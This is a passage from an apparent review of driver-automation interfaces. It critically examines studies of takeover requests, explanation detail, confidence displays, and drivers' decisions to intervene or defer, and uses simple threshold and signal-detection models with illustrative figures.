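Afterwards, people answered four questions: how many people were on the site, what the speed limit was, whether their car had overtaken a truck, and what colour the vehicle in front was. Those who had seen no warning averaged 1.7 correct answers. Those who had seen a warning averaged between 1.1 and 1.2 with the two lower levels of detail, and between 1.4 and 1.8 with the two higher levels. So no level of detail was clearly better than having no warning, at least by this measure.

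Answers to questions about the drive are a doubtful measure of readiness to take over. The colour of the vehicle in front, for example, does not affect how to pass a construction site. The question about the speed limit partly tested whether people had read the display. Sixteen of the 25 people who saw the third level of detail without a voice knew the limit, compared with two of the 25 who saw the second level, which did not show it. People without a warning also had nothing to distract them from the video, and everyone had been told to follow the journey attentively. A driver who had been reading would know much less about the situation when asked to take over.

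When asked whether the car had warned them sufficiently, participants who got no takeover request gave an average rating of 2.4 out of 5, while the groups that got one averaged between 3.6 and 4.3. The eight requests did not differ reliably in these ratings or in mental workload. Colley and colleagues conclude that telling the driver to take over is sufficient.

They also write that adding speech significantly reduced what people knew about the scene, but their figures do not support this. The four groups without speech averaged 1.44 correct answers, and the four with speech averaged 1.39. The only significant effect they report on this score is for the level of detail.

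The larger problem is that participants watched a screen at home, with no wheel or pedals, and never took over. The study therefore cannot show whether knowing the reason for a request would have helped them choose a manoeuvre. In Stanton and colleagues' study, drivers did have to choose, and the cues that helped them indicated which choice was safe. General knowledge of the scene may matter much less than one fact that settles the decision.

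### The hazard against the driver's mental load

The right response also depends on the hazard. In *When Context Dominates*, Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues (2026) compared the effect of the hazard with that of the driver's mental load. Each of 38 licensed drivers completed six simulated takeovers. In half of them, a pedestrian walked into the road and stopped, and in the others, a crashed or stopped vehicle blocked the left lane. Before each takeover request, drivers had no other task, held a conversation, or did a memory exercise in which they compared each item they heard with the one two places earlier.

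With no other task, drivers took an average of 15.1 seconds to deal with the pedestrian and about 6.5 seconds less for the crashed vehicle. They also braked harder for the pedestrian, and their speed varied more. The manoeuvre was 0.4 seconds shorter with the conversation and 0.1 seconds longer with the memory exercise, but neither difference was statistically significant.

These times run from the driver's first input to the moment the hazard was cleared, so they are not reaction times. Some of the difference between the hazards may be unrelated to the driver's readiness. A driver can steer past a stationary vehicle at once but may have to slow down and wait to see where a pedestrian will go, so a longer manoeuvre can be safer.

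The evidence that mental load matters little is also weaker than it looks. The estimates are uncertain by more than two seconds in either direction, so the tasks could have had a noticeable effect. Drivers rated the takeovers as less mentally demanding after the memory exercise than after no task at all, which suggests the exercise did not load them as Azimi and colleagues intended. Both tasks left the driver's eyes free, so we can learn little from the results about someone reading or watching a film.

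Liang and colleagues describe an experiment by Körber and colleagues in which the scene outside again mattered more than a task that occupied the driver's mind but not their eyes. Among younger drivers without another task, the average takeover time rose from 2.58 seconds in light traffic to 3.52 seconds in dense traffic. A phone conversation added 0.1 to 0.4 seconds, depending on the traffic.

This suggests that one wording will not suit every hazard. Azimi and colleagues used the same 15-word spoken request each time, which asked drivers to take control without naming the pedestrian or the crashed vehicle. They did not test whether naming the hazard would help.

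### Why richer interfaces help in some experiments and not in others

Kim and colleagues' review is the broadest summary of these conflicting results. They count 17 results in which a change to the interface shortened takeover time, 8 in which it had no significant effect and 3 in which it made takeover slower. These add up to 28, but the review gives the total as 27. Situation awareness improved in all five experiments that measured it, and the improvement was significant in four.

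The count somewhat favors new interfaces because Kim and colleagues counted an experiment as a success even if it measured takeover time in two ways and only one improved significantly. They also grouped together very different changes, so not all 17 successes are cases in which more detail helped. Some changes added a sound to a silent request, while others were displays that work before any request, such as Kunze and colleagues' heartbeat display.

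In two of the three slower cases, researchers added text or an icon to a request that was already audible. In the third, they added augmented reality to a vibration. The only experiment in the review that fits this description is by Stanton and colleagues, who found no reliable delay in drivers' first reactions. The evidence that richer requests slow drivers down is therefore weak, though it fits the idea that a driver who has heard an alarm gains little from a symbol on the dashboard.

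Several differences between the experiments seem to matter, including whether the added information helps with a stage of the takeover that is causing difficulty. A sound helps a driver who has not noticed the request, and an arrow helps one who doesn't know which way to go. In two experiments, drivers steered sooner when lights or vibrations indicated the direction than when the signal had no direction. In another, the message "Check for hazards" did not change takeover time but led drivers to look in their mirrors, an effect that measuring only takeover time would have missed.

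Whether a display marks the danger or a safe path also affects how drivers respond. Lorenz and colleagues marked either the dangerous part of the road in red or a safe path round it in green. A quarter of the drivers who saw the red marking braked to a stop and did not change lanes, while none of those who saw the green path did. Drivers who saw the green path also took similar routes round the obstacle. Those who saw the red marking did not check the lane beside them before moving over. Like Stanton and colleagues' sphere, the red marking highlighted the danger without showing drivers where to go.

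Time is the other likely factor. In one experiment, a more urgent request sped up drivers who had seven seconds to take over but not those who had three, probably because the scene already looked urgent to them. Kim and colleagues suspect that descriptions of the surroundings help only when drivers have time to use them, and that direct warnings or simple guidance work better in an emergency. The review's 25 experiments each had 16 to 101 participants and differed in hazards, tasks and time available, so it cannot isolate the cause.

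A takeover request may be both quick and informative if a tone comes before the explanation. In an experiment by Forster and colleagues, drivers reading a magazine heard either a simple tone or a tone with a spoken explanation. They looked up equally soon, but put their hands on the wheel sooner with the explanation and found it more useful. The tone had already got their attention, and they could listen while they looked at the road. In the fog, a tone followed by "stationary vehicle" would take about a second longer than the tone alone, and would name the hazard about two seconds before the driver could see it.

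## When drivers take control and when they defer

After a takeover request, the driver knows that they have to take over. A Level 2 driver who notices brake lights far ahead may get no such signal and has to judge alone whether the automation will handle the situation. Intervening unnecessarily is a mistake because sudden braking can surprise the driver behind, but it is usually much less serious than deferring to a car that is about to fail.

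### How likely a failure has to be

A simple model shows how the two mistakes weigh against each other. It is only an illustration, and nobody works through it at the wheel. Let *p* be the driver's estimate of the probability that the car will fail to handle the present situation. Suppose that intervening always prevents a crash and that correct decisions cost nothing. On average, intervening then costs (1 − *p*) times the cost of a needless intervention, and deferring costs *p* times the cost of a missed failure. The driver should therefore intervene when

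*p* / (1 − *p*) > cost of a needless intervention / cost of a missed failure

If a missed failure is 50 times worse than a needless intervention, the right-hand side is 1/50 and the threshold for *p* is 1/51, or about 2%. The threshold depends heavily on this ratio.

| A missed failure is worse by a factor of | Intervene when *p* is above |
|---|---|
| 4 | 20% |
| 10 | 9% |
| 50 | 2% |
| 200 | 0.5% |

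A driver who thinks the car will almost certainly cope may still be right to brake. If the car has a 95% chance of coping, the 5% chance of failure is enough to justify braking when a missed failure is 50 times worse than braking unnecessarily.

With that ratio, a message that raises *p* from 1% to 5% changes what the driver should do. Lowering *p* from 1% to 0.1% does not change it, and neither does raising *p* from 5% to 20%, because the driver should have intervened already. Messages that leave *p* on the same side of the threshold add load without improving this decision, though they may serve another purpose, such as helping the driver choose how hard to brake.

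A driver who is reading can also look up before deciding. Count a needless intervention as 1 unit of cost and a missed failure as 50. Suppose that looking up costs 0.1 units, and that it reveals a coming failure in time in four cases out of five. In the remaining case the driver sees the problem too late, so the average cost of looking first is

0.1 + 0.2 × 50 × *p* = 0.1 + 10*p*

With these figures, the driver should keep reading if *p* is below 0.25%, look up if it is between 0.25% and about 8%, and brake or steer at once if it is higher. An uncertainty display is therefore useful even at levels of doubt too low to justify taking over. When time is short, looking up is the best choice over a narrower range. If looking up came too late in half of all failures, the driver should brake or steer at once when *p* reaches about 3.5%.

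### Better judgement or greater readiness

Information can help drivers tell when the car will fail, or it can make them more willing to intervene whether or not it will. Psychologists separate these effects with signal detection theory, which sorts decisions into four outcomes.

| | Driver intervenes | Driver defers |
|---|---|---|
| The car would have failed | Hit | Miss |
| The car would have coped | False alarm | Correct rejection |

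The hit rate *H* is the share of failures in which the driver intervenes, and the false-alarm rate *F* is the share of safe moments in which the driver intervenes. The function *z* turns each rate into a position on the bell-shaped normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 10% becomes −1.28. Two numbers then describe the driver:

sensitivity *d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

bias *c* = −[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)] / 2

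A higher *d′* means the driver is better at telling failures from safe moments. A lower *c* means the driver is more inclined to intervene in any situation.

The invented figures below compare drivers with no display to drivers with one of two displays. Display A only makes drivers readier to intervene, and display B only improves their judgement. The last two rows assume 10 failures among 1,000 safe moments, and that missing a failure is 50 times worse than intervening needlessly.

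| | No display | Display A | Display B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 50% | 70% | 64% |
| False-alarm rate | 10% | 22% | 5% |
| Sensitivity *d′* | 1.3 | 1.3 | 2.0 |
| Bias *c* | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.64 |
| Number of interventions | 105 | 227 | 56 |
| Total cost | 350 | 370 | 230 |

Display A more than doubles the number of interventions. It prevents two more crashes, but the harm from 120 extra false alarms slightly outweighs that benefit. Display B prevents between one and two more crashes while nearly halving the number of interventions. A researcher who only counted interventions would conclude that display B had made drivers more passive. Li and colleagues' count of brake presses could mislead in the same way.

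Greater readiness can still be worthwhile if failures are common. With 50 failures instead of 10, the total loss would be 970 units with display A and 1,350 without a display.

Experience can also change how readily drivers take control. *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* draws on interviews with Tesla drivers, who became more likely to switch the automation off after it had braked harshly for no reason. One driver stopped using it for about a month after the car slowed from 80 to about 40 mph on a motorway in perfect weather. This avoided any further failures during that month, but the driver also went without the automation in situations where it would have worked.

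### Confidence that shifts reliance without improving it

To measure both effects, researchers need many decisions from each person and must know which were right. Driving experiments rarely provide enough decisions, because each participant meets only a few emergencies. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, used a different task. They asked 131 students to choose which of two uncrewed vehicles to send on a mission. A computer recommended one, and the students had up to 25 seconds to accept or reject its advice. Each student made 200 decisions, and the advice was right 75% of the time.

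About half of the students also saw how confident the computer was. The researchers had told them that "highly confident" meant a 90% chance of being right and "somewhat confident" a 60% chance. When the stated confidence was lower, these students accepted less of the correct advice and rejected more of the wrong advice. They also took longer and reported a higher workload. They had become more inclined to disagree with the computer, but their ability to tell correct advice from wrong advice had not reliably changed. Overall, they did no better than the students who saw no confidence information.

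The threshold model could explain this result. If accepting wrong advice and rejecting correct advice are equally bad, and a person has no other information, advice is worth following whenever it is more likely to be right than wrong. Both 90% and 60% are above that 50% threshold, so following the advice was the better choice with either label. Tatasciore and colleagues contrast their result with a 2006 study by McGuirl and Sarter, who gave pilots similar information about icing on an aircraft. In that study, low-confidence advice was right only 25% of the time, so it was usually best to reject it. Pilots given the confidence information accepted wrong advice less often than pilots who knew only the system's average reliability.

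The same labels would need a different scale in a car. If a missed failure is 50 times worse than a needless intervention, a driver should act whenever the chance that the car will cope is below about 98%. The driver should then act whether the label is "highly confident" (90%) or "somewhat confident" (60%). Useful labels would have to distinguish 99.9% from 95%, and car makers would need a lot of data to verify those figures.

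In one half of the session, the students also saw how the computer had assessed each vehicle, including any factor it had missed. This explanation improved their sensitivity, made them faster and lowered their workload, but it also made them more inclined to agree with the computer. They accepted more of its correct advice but rejected no more of its wrong advice. That helps someone choosing a vehicle, but it would do little for a Level 2 driver, whose main job is to catch the automation's errors.

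The participants in Tatasciore and colleagues' study were novices doing a single task with nobody at risk. Tatasciore and colleagues suggest that confidence information may help more when people are busy and have less time to check the advice. Many drivers are in that position, so the lack of an overall benefit may not carry over to cars. The results do show why a change in drivers' reliance is weak evidence of better judgement. With confidence bars, drivers in Helldin and colleagues' study trusted the automation less and took over faster, which could reflect either better judgement about when to rely on it or a general drop in reliance.

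### Waiting for the alarm

Drivers can often see trouble developing before any system reports it. For example, when a slow tractor appears round a bend on a country road, a line of vehicles brakes one after another, and a driver who notices can slow down before the vehicle directly ahead does. He, Kanaan and Donmez, in *In-vehicle Displays to Support Driver Anticipation of Traffic Conflicts in Automated Vehicles*, studied whether displays encourage or discourage this kind of early action.

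The Toronto researchers recruited 24 experienced drivers and 24 novices for a simulator study. The car had Level 2 automation, which kept it in its lane and at a distance from the vehicle ahead but could brake only gently, at up to about 3 m/s². Drivers could also earn money by picking out phrases on a touchscreen whenever they chose.

Sixteen people drove with each of three displays. The basic display showed only whether the automation was on. The capability display added up to four green bars on the road, which showed how hard the vehicle ahead could brake with the car still able to stop in time. If the car could not handle the situation, the bars turned red, a brake symbol appeared and three beeps sounded. The third display kept all of this and added a small diagram of the surrounding traffic, showing the relevant vehicles, their likely paths and possible conflicts.

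Each driver met eight developing conflicts. The driver had to act to avoid a collision in four of them, and the automation could handle the other four. Raters judged from videos whether drivers acted before the conflict began (for example, by braking or lowering the set speed) or at least prepared to act (for example, by moving a foot to the pedal).

| Compared with the basic display | Capability display | Capability and traffic display |
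|---|---|---|
| Action before the conflict | None in 128 conflicts | No reliable difference |
| Action or preparation | Odds about a quarter as high | Odds 2.6 times as high |
| Share of time on the phrase task once trouble was visible | Higher | Lower |
| Smallest gap when the driver had to act | Longer | Longest |
| Smallest gap when the car could cope | Shorter | No reliable difference |
| Trust, on a scale from 1 to 7 | 1.6 points higher | 0.9 points higher |

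Drivers with the capability display never acted early. They took longer to look at the signs of trouble and looked at them less. A few moved a foot or hand into position and then waited for the beeps. He and colleagues interpret this as overreliance. The display also helped when drivers had to act, however, presumably because the beeps prompted them to respond.

Waiting can be reasonable if the alarm is dependable. Suppose a driver thinks there is a 5% chance that the car will fail, and knows that the alarm sounds in time for 95% of failures and never sounds needlessly. If it stays silent when it should have sounded, the chance of failure drops to

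0.05 × 0.05 / (0.05 × 0.05 + 0.95) = 0.26%

That is well below the 2% threshold, so the driver can defer. If the alarm caught only half of the failures, silence would leave the chance of a failure at 2.6%, and the driver should act. In the Toronto simulator the alarm never failed, but it sounded only after the conflict had begun, so silence before then was no evidence that the traffic ahead was safe. Drivers who treated it as reassurance lost time they could have used to slow down gently.

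Adding the traffic diagram reversed the effect on preparation, but whether it improved drivers' judgement is less clear. The rise in action or preparation did not differ reliably between the conflicts in which drivers had to act and those the car could handle (*p* = 0.19). That fits a general increase in readiness, although 48 drivers are too few to rule out that they also got better at telling the two kinds of conflict apart. The two were also hard to distinguish by eye. In the tractor scenario, for example, the first vehicle in the line was 152 metres ahead when the driver had to act and 213 metres ahead when the car could cope.

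Preparing to brake more often does much less harm than braking more often. A foot that hovers over the pedal unnecessarily does not surprise anyone, and it saves time if the car does fail. The diagram may therefore be worthwhile even if it only made drivers readier. He et al. conclude that it also led to more appropriate reliance. The gaps partly support this conclusion, since drivers with the diagram kept the largest gap when they had to act. But those gaps include responses to the beeps, so they do not measure early decisions alone.

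The richest display did not evidently overload anyone. Average workload was 40 out of 100 with the basic display, 31 with the capability display and 35 with the traffic diagram, and the differences were not reliable. Experienced drivers seem to have used the diagram better than novices, because they kept a longer gap when they had it. Experience made no reliable difference to how often drivers acted or prepared early.

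Several features of the experiment limit how far these results apply. The researchers asked participants to use the automation as much as possible and take over only when necessary, which would have discouraged early action with every display. No group had the traffic diagram without the capability bars and the alarm, so the diagram's own effect is unknown. The diagram also relied on perfect information from the simulator about which vehicles mattered. A real car would have to receive much of this information by radio from other vehicles and the road, and pick out the relevant parts itself.

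### When drivers doubt the request

Drivers may also refuse when the car asks them to take over. Taylor, Wang and Jeon (2023), in *Reliable and transparent in-vehicle agents lead to higher behavioral trust*, gave 30 people that choice in a simulated Level 3 car. A small humanoid robot in the car spoke the takeover requests and other messages. If a driver refused a request, the car avoided the obstacle by itself.

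The robot gave half of the participants only correct information, while one in three pieces of information it gave the other half was wrong. On the first drive, it gave each "how" message together with its "why" message. On the second, it gave only basic information about the event and let drivers ask for more up to twice, but nine of the 30 never asked.

With the full explanation, drivers complied about equally often whether or not the information was reliable, but with the shorter message, those who heard unreliable information complied less often (*p* = 0.035). Taylor and colleagues conclude that full explanations can hide a system's unreliability, because drivers keep trusting a robot that explains itself even when some of its explanations are wrong.

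The evidence for this is thin. Drivers refused only nine of 240 requests, so a few people's decisions could have produced the difference. Everyone also had the shorter messages on the second drive. By then, the drivers with the unreliable robot had heard several minutes of wrong information and may have lost patience with the robot regardless of how long its messages were.

Compliance is also an incomplete measure of judgement, because a driver who accepted every request without thinking would get a perfect score. The car issued requests when its automation was supposed to have reached a limit, so all of them were meant to be necessary. Calculating *d′* would require unnecessary requests for comparison.

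The effect on response time is more convincing. Drivers switched the automation off 1.54 seconds after the request when the information was reliable, and 2.45 seconds after the request when it was unreliable. Taylor and colleagues suggest that drivers who had heard wrong information checked the road before acting. At 100 km/h, a car travels 25 metres in the extra 0.9 seconds. The delay may be worthwhile if the request is doubtful, but it leaves the driver less time to act when the request is genuine.

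### Half a second to weigh a suggestion

A car may sometimes suggest what to do and leave the decision to the driver. Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Actual Achieved Gain and Optimal Perceived Gain*, modelled this choice in much the same way as the threshold model. They first asked 315 people to rate the possible outcomes of three decisions on a scale from −10 to 10. These are the average ratings for a junction where another vehicle might be coming from the side.

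| | Another vehicle is coming | The road is clear |
|---|---|---|
| Driver avoids it | 5.57 | 0.25 |
| Driver carries on | −3.96 | 2.77 |

A driver loses 5.57 + 3.96 = 9.53 points by failing to avoid a vehicle, and 2.77 − 0.25 = 2.52 points by avoiding one that is not there. The first mistake is therefore only 3.8 times as bad as the second. If the car suggests carrying on, a driver with these values should ignore the suggestion when the chance that it is wrong exceeds 21%.

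That is a very high risk to accept at a junction, and it probably reflects the rating scale more than people's real values. People can't rate a crash as 50 times worse than a short delay on a scale that stops at 10, so a decision that is optimal in this model could be reckless on the road.

In the next experiment, 54 people watched simulated drives on a monitor and answered the car's suggestions by pressing a key. A voice had told them whether the car was right 60%, 90% or 99% of the time. With no time limit, they took 3.5 seconds on average to answer. They followed more suggestions when the stated accuracy was higher, and they scored 15.4% below the maximum possible.

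A further experiment, also with 54 people, fixed the accuracy at 90% and limited the time for each decision.

| Time allowed | Shortfall from the best possible score |
|---|---|
| 2.5 s | 24.4% |
| 1.5 s | 38.4% |
| 0.5 s | 48.8% |

Under pressure, people used simpler rules. They followed the car's suggestion more often when a collision was possible, and chose the cautious option more often when deciding whether to overtake or which route to take. One participant reported having "no time to think but to press what I hear". A driver with half a second to respond has no time to combine an accuracy figure with the suggestion, so the figure is of little use.

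Zhang and colleagues then tried to improve rushed decisions by playing three short beeps before a suggestion. People achieved 79% of the best score when the beeps sounded only in the kinds of situation where earlier participants had chosen badly, compared with 40.5% when the beeps sounded every time and 29% with no beeps. An alert may therefore work better if it is rare, but the trial had only eight participants, who made 12 decisions in each condition.

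All of these people knew a decision was due because the car had just prompted them to make one. They pressed a key and did not see what happened afterwards. A supervising driver also has to recognise, without a prompt, that a decision is needed.

### Watching the hazard without acting

Many safeguards for Level 2 driving are meant to keep the driver's eyes on the road, on the assumption that a driver who sees a hazard will respond to it. Victor and colleagues (2018), in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, tested that assumption on a test track with 106 Volvo employees. Each sat at the wheel of a Volvo XC90 that drove itself behind another car at up to 70 km/h. After 30 minutes without a collision threat, the car in front swerved round an inflatable dummy car or a filled garbage bag, and the driver had about three seconds to respond. The object had also been visible as the road curved, 14 seconds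 before the car would reach it.

In the first experiment, the car braked for the dummy by itself, and only one of the 30 drivers steered before it did. Eleven had looked away from the road for more than eight seconds at some point in the drive, and one was asleep when the dummy came into view.

For the remaining 76 drivers, the car did not brake. These drivers had clearer instructions about their duty to supervise and received warnings if they looked away too long. The warnings improved where they looked, but 21 of the 76 (28%) still crashed while looking at the object. Sixteen of those 21 were among the 60 drivers who had learned in classroom training about a week earlier that the car would not brake for certain obstacles. Half of the 60 also had reminders to keep their hands on the wheel.

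Five of the 16 drivers in the second experiment hit the garbage bag. All five had their eyes on the road throughout the last five seconds, but none had a hand on the wheel. Afterwards, they rated their trust that the car would handle the situation at 6.2 out of 7, compared with 3.5 for those who had steered round the bag. One of the five had been about to steer but "thought the car would steer away from the bag". Two had decided not to intervene.

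The threshold model helps to explain how an attentive driver can do this. The chance that the car will fail is the product of two probabilities:

*p* = chance of a hazard ahead × chance that the car will not deal with it

Looking at the road tells drivers whether an obstacle is there, but not whether the car will handle it. A driver can be certain that there is a bag on the road and still believe that the car handles 99 obstacles out of 100. For that driver *p*, the chance that the car fails, is 1%, and deferring looks like the right choice. Reminders to watch the road cannot correct that belief.

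Training should correct this, but drivers' own experience can work against it. Half an hour of faultless driving makes the car seem capable, even though following another car along a clear road doesn't show how the automation would respond to a bag in the lane. Drivers in the second experiment did see a fault when the car drifted into the next lane halfway through, but six of the 16 did nothing. The car then steered back by itself, which may have taught those six that it corrects its own mistakes.

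*Great expectations* (Engström, Bärgman and colleagues, 2017) describes driving in terms of predictive processing, a theory in which the brain constantly predicts what will happen and responds to errors in its predictions. In an ordinary car, a driver who sees a bag in the lane has to act at once, knowing that nobody else will steer. A driver who expects the automation to steer has no prediction error until the car fails to respond to the bag, and by then much of the time to react has gone.

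The test track figures show how little time is left. The braking needed is calculated by assuming that the car slows steadily from 70 km/h and stops just short of the object.

| Time to the object at 70 km/h | Distance | Braking needed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 s | 58 m | 3.2 m/s² |
| 2 s | 39 m | 4.9 m/s² |
| 1 s | 19 m | 9.7 m/s² |

In the first experiment, the automatic braking began when the car was two seconds from the object. Before then, a driver could not have told from the car's behavior whether it was going to brake. A driver who waited to find out would have had two seconds left to notice, decide and act.

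Drivers with their hands off the wheel can take more than a second to begin steering. In *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction*, a simulator study with 32 drivers, steering reactions took 1.18 to 1.74 seconds when the Level 2 automation reached its limit in a bend, and none of the drivers stayed in their lane. The study also tested how drivers responded to the car braking unnecessarily. They could override the braking by pressing the accelerator, but 25 of the 32 did not succeed, although half of the group had received the kind of information found in the manual. A driver may therefore recognize that the car is wrong and still not know which control to use.

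Drivers may also find steering harder when they have not been doing it. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* describes an experiment by Navarro and colleagues in which drivers looked further down the road when the car steered for them. When they had to take over to avoid an obstacle, they swerved more and came closer to hitting it than drivers who had been steering themselves. In manual driving, the eyes continually guide the hands, and automatic steering breaks that link.

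The 28% crash rate on the test track may overstate how often drivers would crash in more dangerous situations. Some drivers who hit the bag said that it was a controlled test and that a collision would probably have been harmless. Drivers have less reason to intervene when a crash would do little harm. All the participants worked for the company that made the car, which may have added to their trust. But they also knew they were in a test, which may have made them more alert than ordinary drivers.

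An interface could help most by showing, before the last safe moment to act, whether the car has recognised the object and what it will do. "Steering round obstacle" would tell the driver to defer, while "Obstacle ahead: steer" would make clear that the driver must act. Such messages work only for objects the car has detected, and drivers who come to depend on them may become passive, as Koo and colleagues suspected of people who heard only "Car is braking". Victor and colleagues draw the stricter conclusion that a car should either be safe without the driver's help or make it unmistakable that the driver is in charge and shares the driving throughout.

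## What cars on the road show

The drivers in Victor and colleagues' test-track study had one car with one automated mode and nothing else to attend to. A privately owned car may have several modes, driver aids that beep, and a touchscreen for everything from music to heating. These demand the driver's attention in three different ways. Information about the automation, such as its mode or what it has detected, can help a driver decide whether to intervene. Warnings from driver aids usually concern the driver's own driving, such as drifting over a lane marking. Entertainment and settings mostly have nothing to do with the automation or the driving. Most of the public evidence on distraction is about touchscreens and warnings, so it cannot be used to tell whether explanations from the automation overload drivers.

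### A hidden driver in the back seat

Kim's on-road study, part of a dissertation at Delft University of Technology (TU Delft), deals with information about the automation. Sixteen people drove a modified Volvo XC90 on a city highway in Gothenburg at up to 80 km/h. The car had a working Level 2 system, but its Level 3 mode was simulated. A researcher hidden in the back seat did the driving while another changed the displays from a tablet. This method, known as Wizard of Oz, lets people experience a more advanced car in real traffic without building one.

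Each person drove out for about 20 minutes with one display and back for 20 minutes with another. In each direction, the car offered four times to take over the driving and later prompted the driver to resume. The test leader explained beforehand that drivers had to hold down two buttons on the steering wheel to switch Level 3 on or off.

Display A was minimal and relied on colours and icons. Display B showed a picture of the car, the functions in use and more text. When Level 3 was about to end, both displayed "please take over" and the seat belt tightened slightly. Display B also told drivers to press and hold the buttons.

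| What went wrong | Times with display A | Times with display B |
|---|---|---|
| Driver switched Level 2 off by accident | 4 | 2 |
| Driver failed to switch Level 3 on | 9 | 7 |
| Driver failed to take control back from Level 3 | 16 | 3 |
| Driver took hands off the wheel at Level 2 | 4 | 7 |
| Driver kept hands on the wheel at Level 3 | 7 | 5 |
| Driver was unsure of the mode after taking over | 0 | 3 |

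Apart from failures to take back control, drivers made 24 errors with each display. The fuller display's whole advantage therefore came from the moment when it named the action the driver had to perform. Drivers who failed had either put their hands on the wheel and assumed that was enough, or let go of the buttons too soon. If everyone received all four requests, about one in four failed with display A and one in twenty with display B. Drivers in Stanton and colleagues' simulator study also did best with cues that showed them what to do.

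The same text was too much for some drivers. One found it helpful but said it went by too fast to read properly, and another found it too small and too long. Even so, eleven of the sixteen preferred display B, mainly because it gave more information about the driving mode.

The instruction also made up for an awkward control. Grabbing the wheel didn't end automated driving, though most people would expect it to, and if it had, nobody would have needed to read an instruction. Kim argues that a better display can't remove confusion that comes from how the system works. Three drivers, for example, were unsure of the mode after taking over from Level 3. The car always returned to manual driving, but two had expected it to go back to Level 2, which they had been using before. A driver who believes this may wait for the car to brake for the vehicle ahead, and at 80 km/h the car travels 22 metres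 every second.

Drivers most often lacked an explanation of the system's behaviour. Three people switched Level 2 off by pressing a pedal, and one of them said, "I do not know why (it disengaged)". Four tried to start Level 3 where it was unavailable, some repeatedly, because the display did not explain why it would not start. Four others said they valued seeing which vehicles and lane markings the car had detected. One driver supposed that the car detected the traffic around it but had no way to tell. The spoken explanations in simulators mostly gave the reason for a manoeuvre, whereas several of these drivers needed to know why a mode had switched off or would not start.

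Adding a sound may not be enough to make a mode change noticeable. Kim cites a 2020 study by Wilson and colleagues in which a driver did not notice an accidental switch-off of the automation, even though the car signalled it on screen and with a sound.

These findings cover only people's first hour with an unfamiliar car. Six of the ten drivers who had trouble switching on Level 3 failed only at their first attempt. Kim also writes that nobody succeeded at the first request, which is hard to reconcile with only ten drivers having trouble. An owner would presumably learn the buttons within days. Practice is less likely to help when Level 3 won't switch on and the car doesn't show why, because the driver can't tell which condition wasn't met.

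The study provides little evidence about overload in an emergency, because no takeover was urgent and the hidden driver did not make the mistakes that software makes. Drivers also had help that owners do not have, from a test leader who sat next to them and gave advice when things went wrong.

### Level 2 in everyday use

Five of the sixteen drivers took their hands off the wheel at Level 2, despite instructions to keep them on. Kim suggests they may have misunderstood the rule, confused the two modes, tested the car's limits, or carried over a habit from Level 3.

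Misunderstanding is common enough among German drivers to be a plausible explanation. Cash.Online's *Allianz Ablenkungsstudie* reports a survey by the insurer Allianz in which 13% of respondents believed that Level 2 systems expressly allow drivers to take both hands off the wheel permanently. The same share thought the ban on using a phone no longer applied, and 7% thought a short sleep was possible. People who had used such systems gave similar answers. Either using the systems had not corrected these beliefs, or buyers had been more mistaken to begin with.

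Some drivers use the automation to free themselves for other things. In Allianz's *Studie Ablenkung und moderne Technik* (2022), 24% said they had used an active assistance system to do something else, such as using a phone, up from 18% in the previous survey. According to Cash.Online's *Allianz Kfz-Ablenkungsstudie*, drivers who misused a function such as lane keeping to take both hands off the wheel for long periods had a 56% higher accident risk. This association doesn't establish that letting go of the wheel caused the extra accidents, because drivers who do so may also speed or follow too closely, and would then have more accidents in any car.

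The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, sees a similar pattern. Jessica Jermakian, its head of vehicle research, says in Motor1's *The IIHS Tells Us Which Driver Aids Actually Work* that front crash prevention has cut front-to-rear collisions by half, and that lane-departure warnings and blind-spot monitoring also help. Adaptive cruise control and lane centring together make up a typical Level 2 system, and she says of this combination, "We don't see a benefit from that type of technology." People are also more likely to do secondary tasks while using it.

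A finding of no benefit does not show that the automation causes harm. The automation could prevent some crashes while inattention causes about as many, leaving the total unchanged. Cars with Level 2 systems also usually have automatic emergency braking, which leaves fewer crashes for lane centring to prevent. Jermakian's remark, a summary given in an interview, does not include the figures needed to choose between these explanations, but it does suggest that drivers on the road turn their spare attention to other things.

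The IIHS favours driver monitoring, in which cameras detect when a driver looks away and the car issues an alert. This gives the driver another message to take in, though it concerns their behaviour rather than the traffic. In Victor and colleagues' test-track study, similar reminders brought drivers' eyes back to the road, but 28% of those drivers still hit the obstacle.

None of these road studies links what a car displayed to whether the driver intervened. For safety, Kim's participants were not allowed to brake or steer at Level 3, so that study could not show whether they would have intervened in that mode. The surveys asked about habits over months or years. To test for a link, researchers would have to log each message, each press of the brake, and what the automation was about to do.

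### Warnings that drivers switch off

Car owners can often switch off a warning they dislike, whereas in a simulator the researcher decides which messages the driver gets. The insurer Allianz surveyed road users in five countries for *Half of UK truck drivers switch off safety assistance systems*. Among drivers of heavy vehicles such as trucks and vans, the share who "often" or "sometimes" switched off their assistance systems was 54% in the United Kingdom and France, 50% in Germany, 48% in Spain and 47% in Italy. They said the systems were impractical, annoying or unnecessary, or sometimes did not work properly.

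These are drivers' own accounts, and they group people who silence every alarm each morning with people who once turned one off in roadworks. Professional drivers also spend far longer with the warnings than private owners, often on crowded streets where sensors have much to react to. There is less evidence on car drivers. Auto Bild's *Assistenzsysteme im Auto* reports that only 35% were "very satisfied" with their driver aids and that false alarms reduce acceptance.

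A fairly accurate system can produce mostly false alarms because real emergencies are rare. Suppose a driver needs a warning once every 5,000 km, and the system gives it nine times out of ten but also gives a false alarm once every 100 km. Over 50,000 km, the driver hears 9 useful warnings and 500 false ones, so fewer than 2% are useful. Halving the false alarms would raise that share to only about 3.5%. In this invented example, a driver who thinks the warnings are pointless is right about nearly all of them, but would miss nine useful ones over that distance by turning the system off.

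An interface that gives too many warnings can lead drivers to disable useful ones, and the loss can be considerable. The IIHS considers lane-departure warnings beneficial, for example, but they do not help a driver who has turned them off.

Short experiments are poorly suited to detecting this. Most of the displays in the earlier sections were used for less than an hour, and their users could not remove them. Kim cites Mehrotra and colleagues (2022), who found that long exposure to signals combining sound, sight and touch led to annoyance. The combination that gets the fastest response in a half-hour drive could be the one owners like least after a year. Takeover requests may cause less annoyance than lane warnings because a driver who gets one nearly always needs to act.

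### Searching through menus

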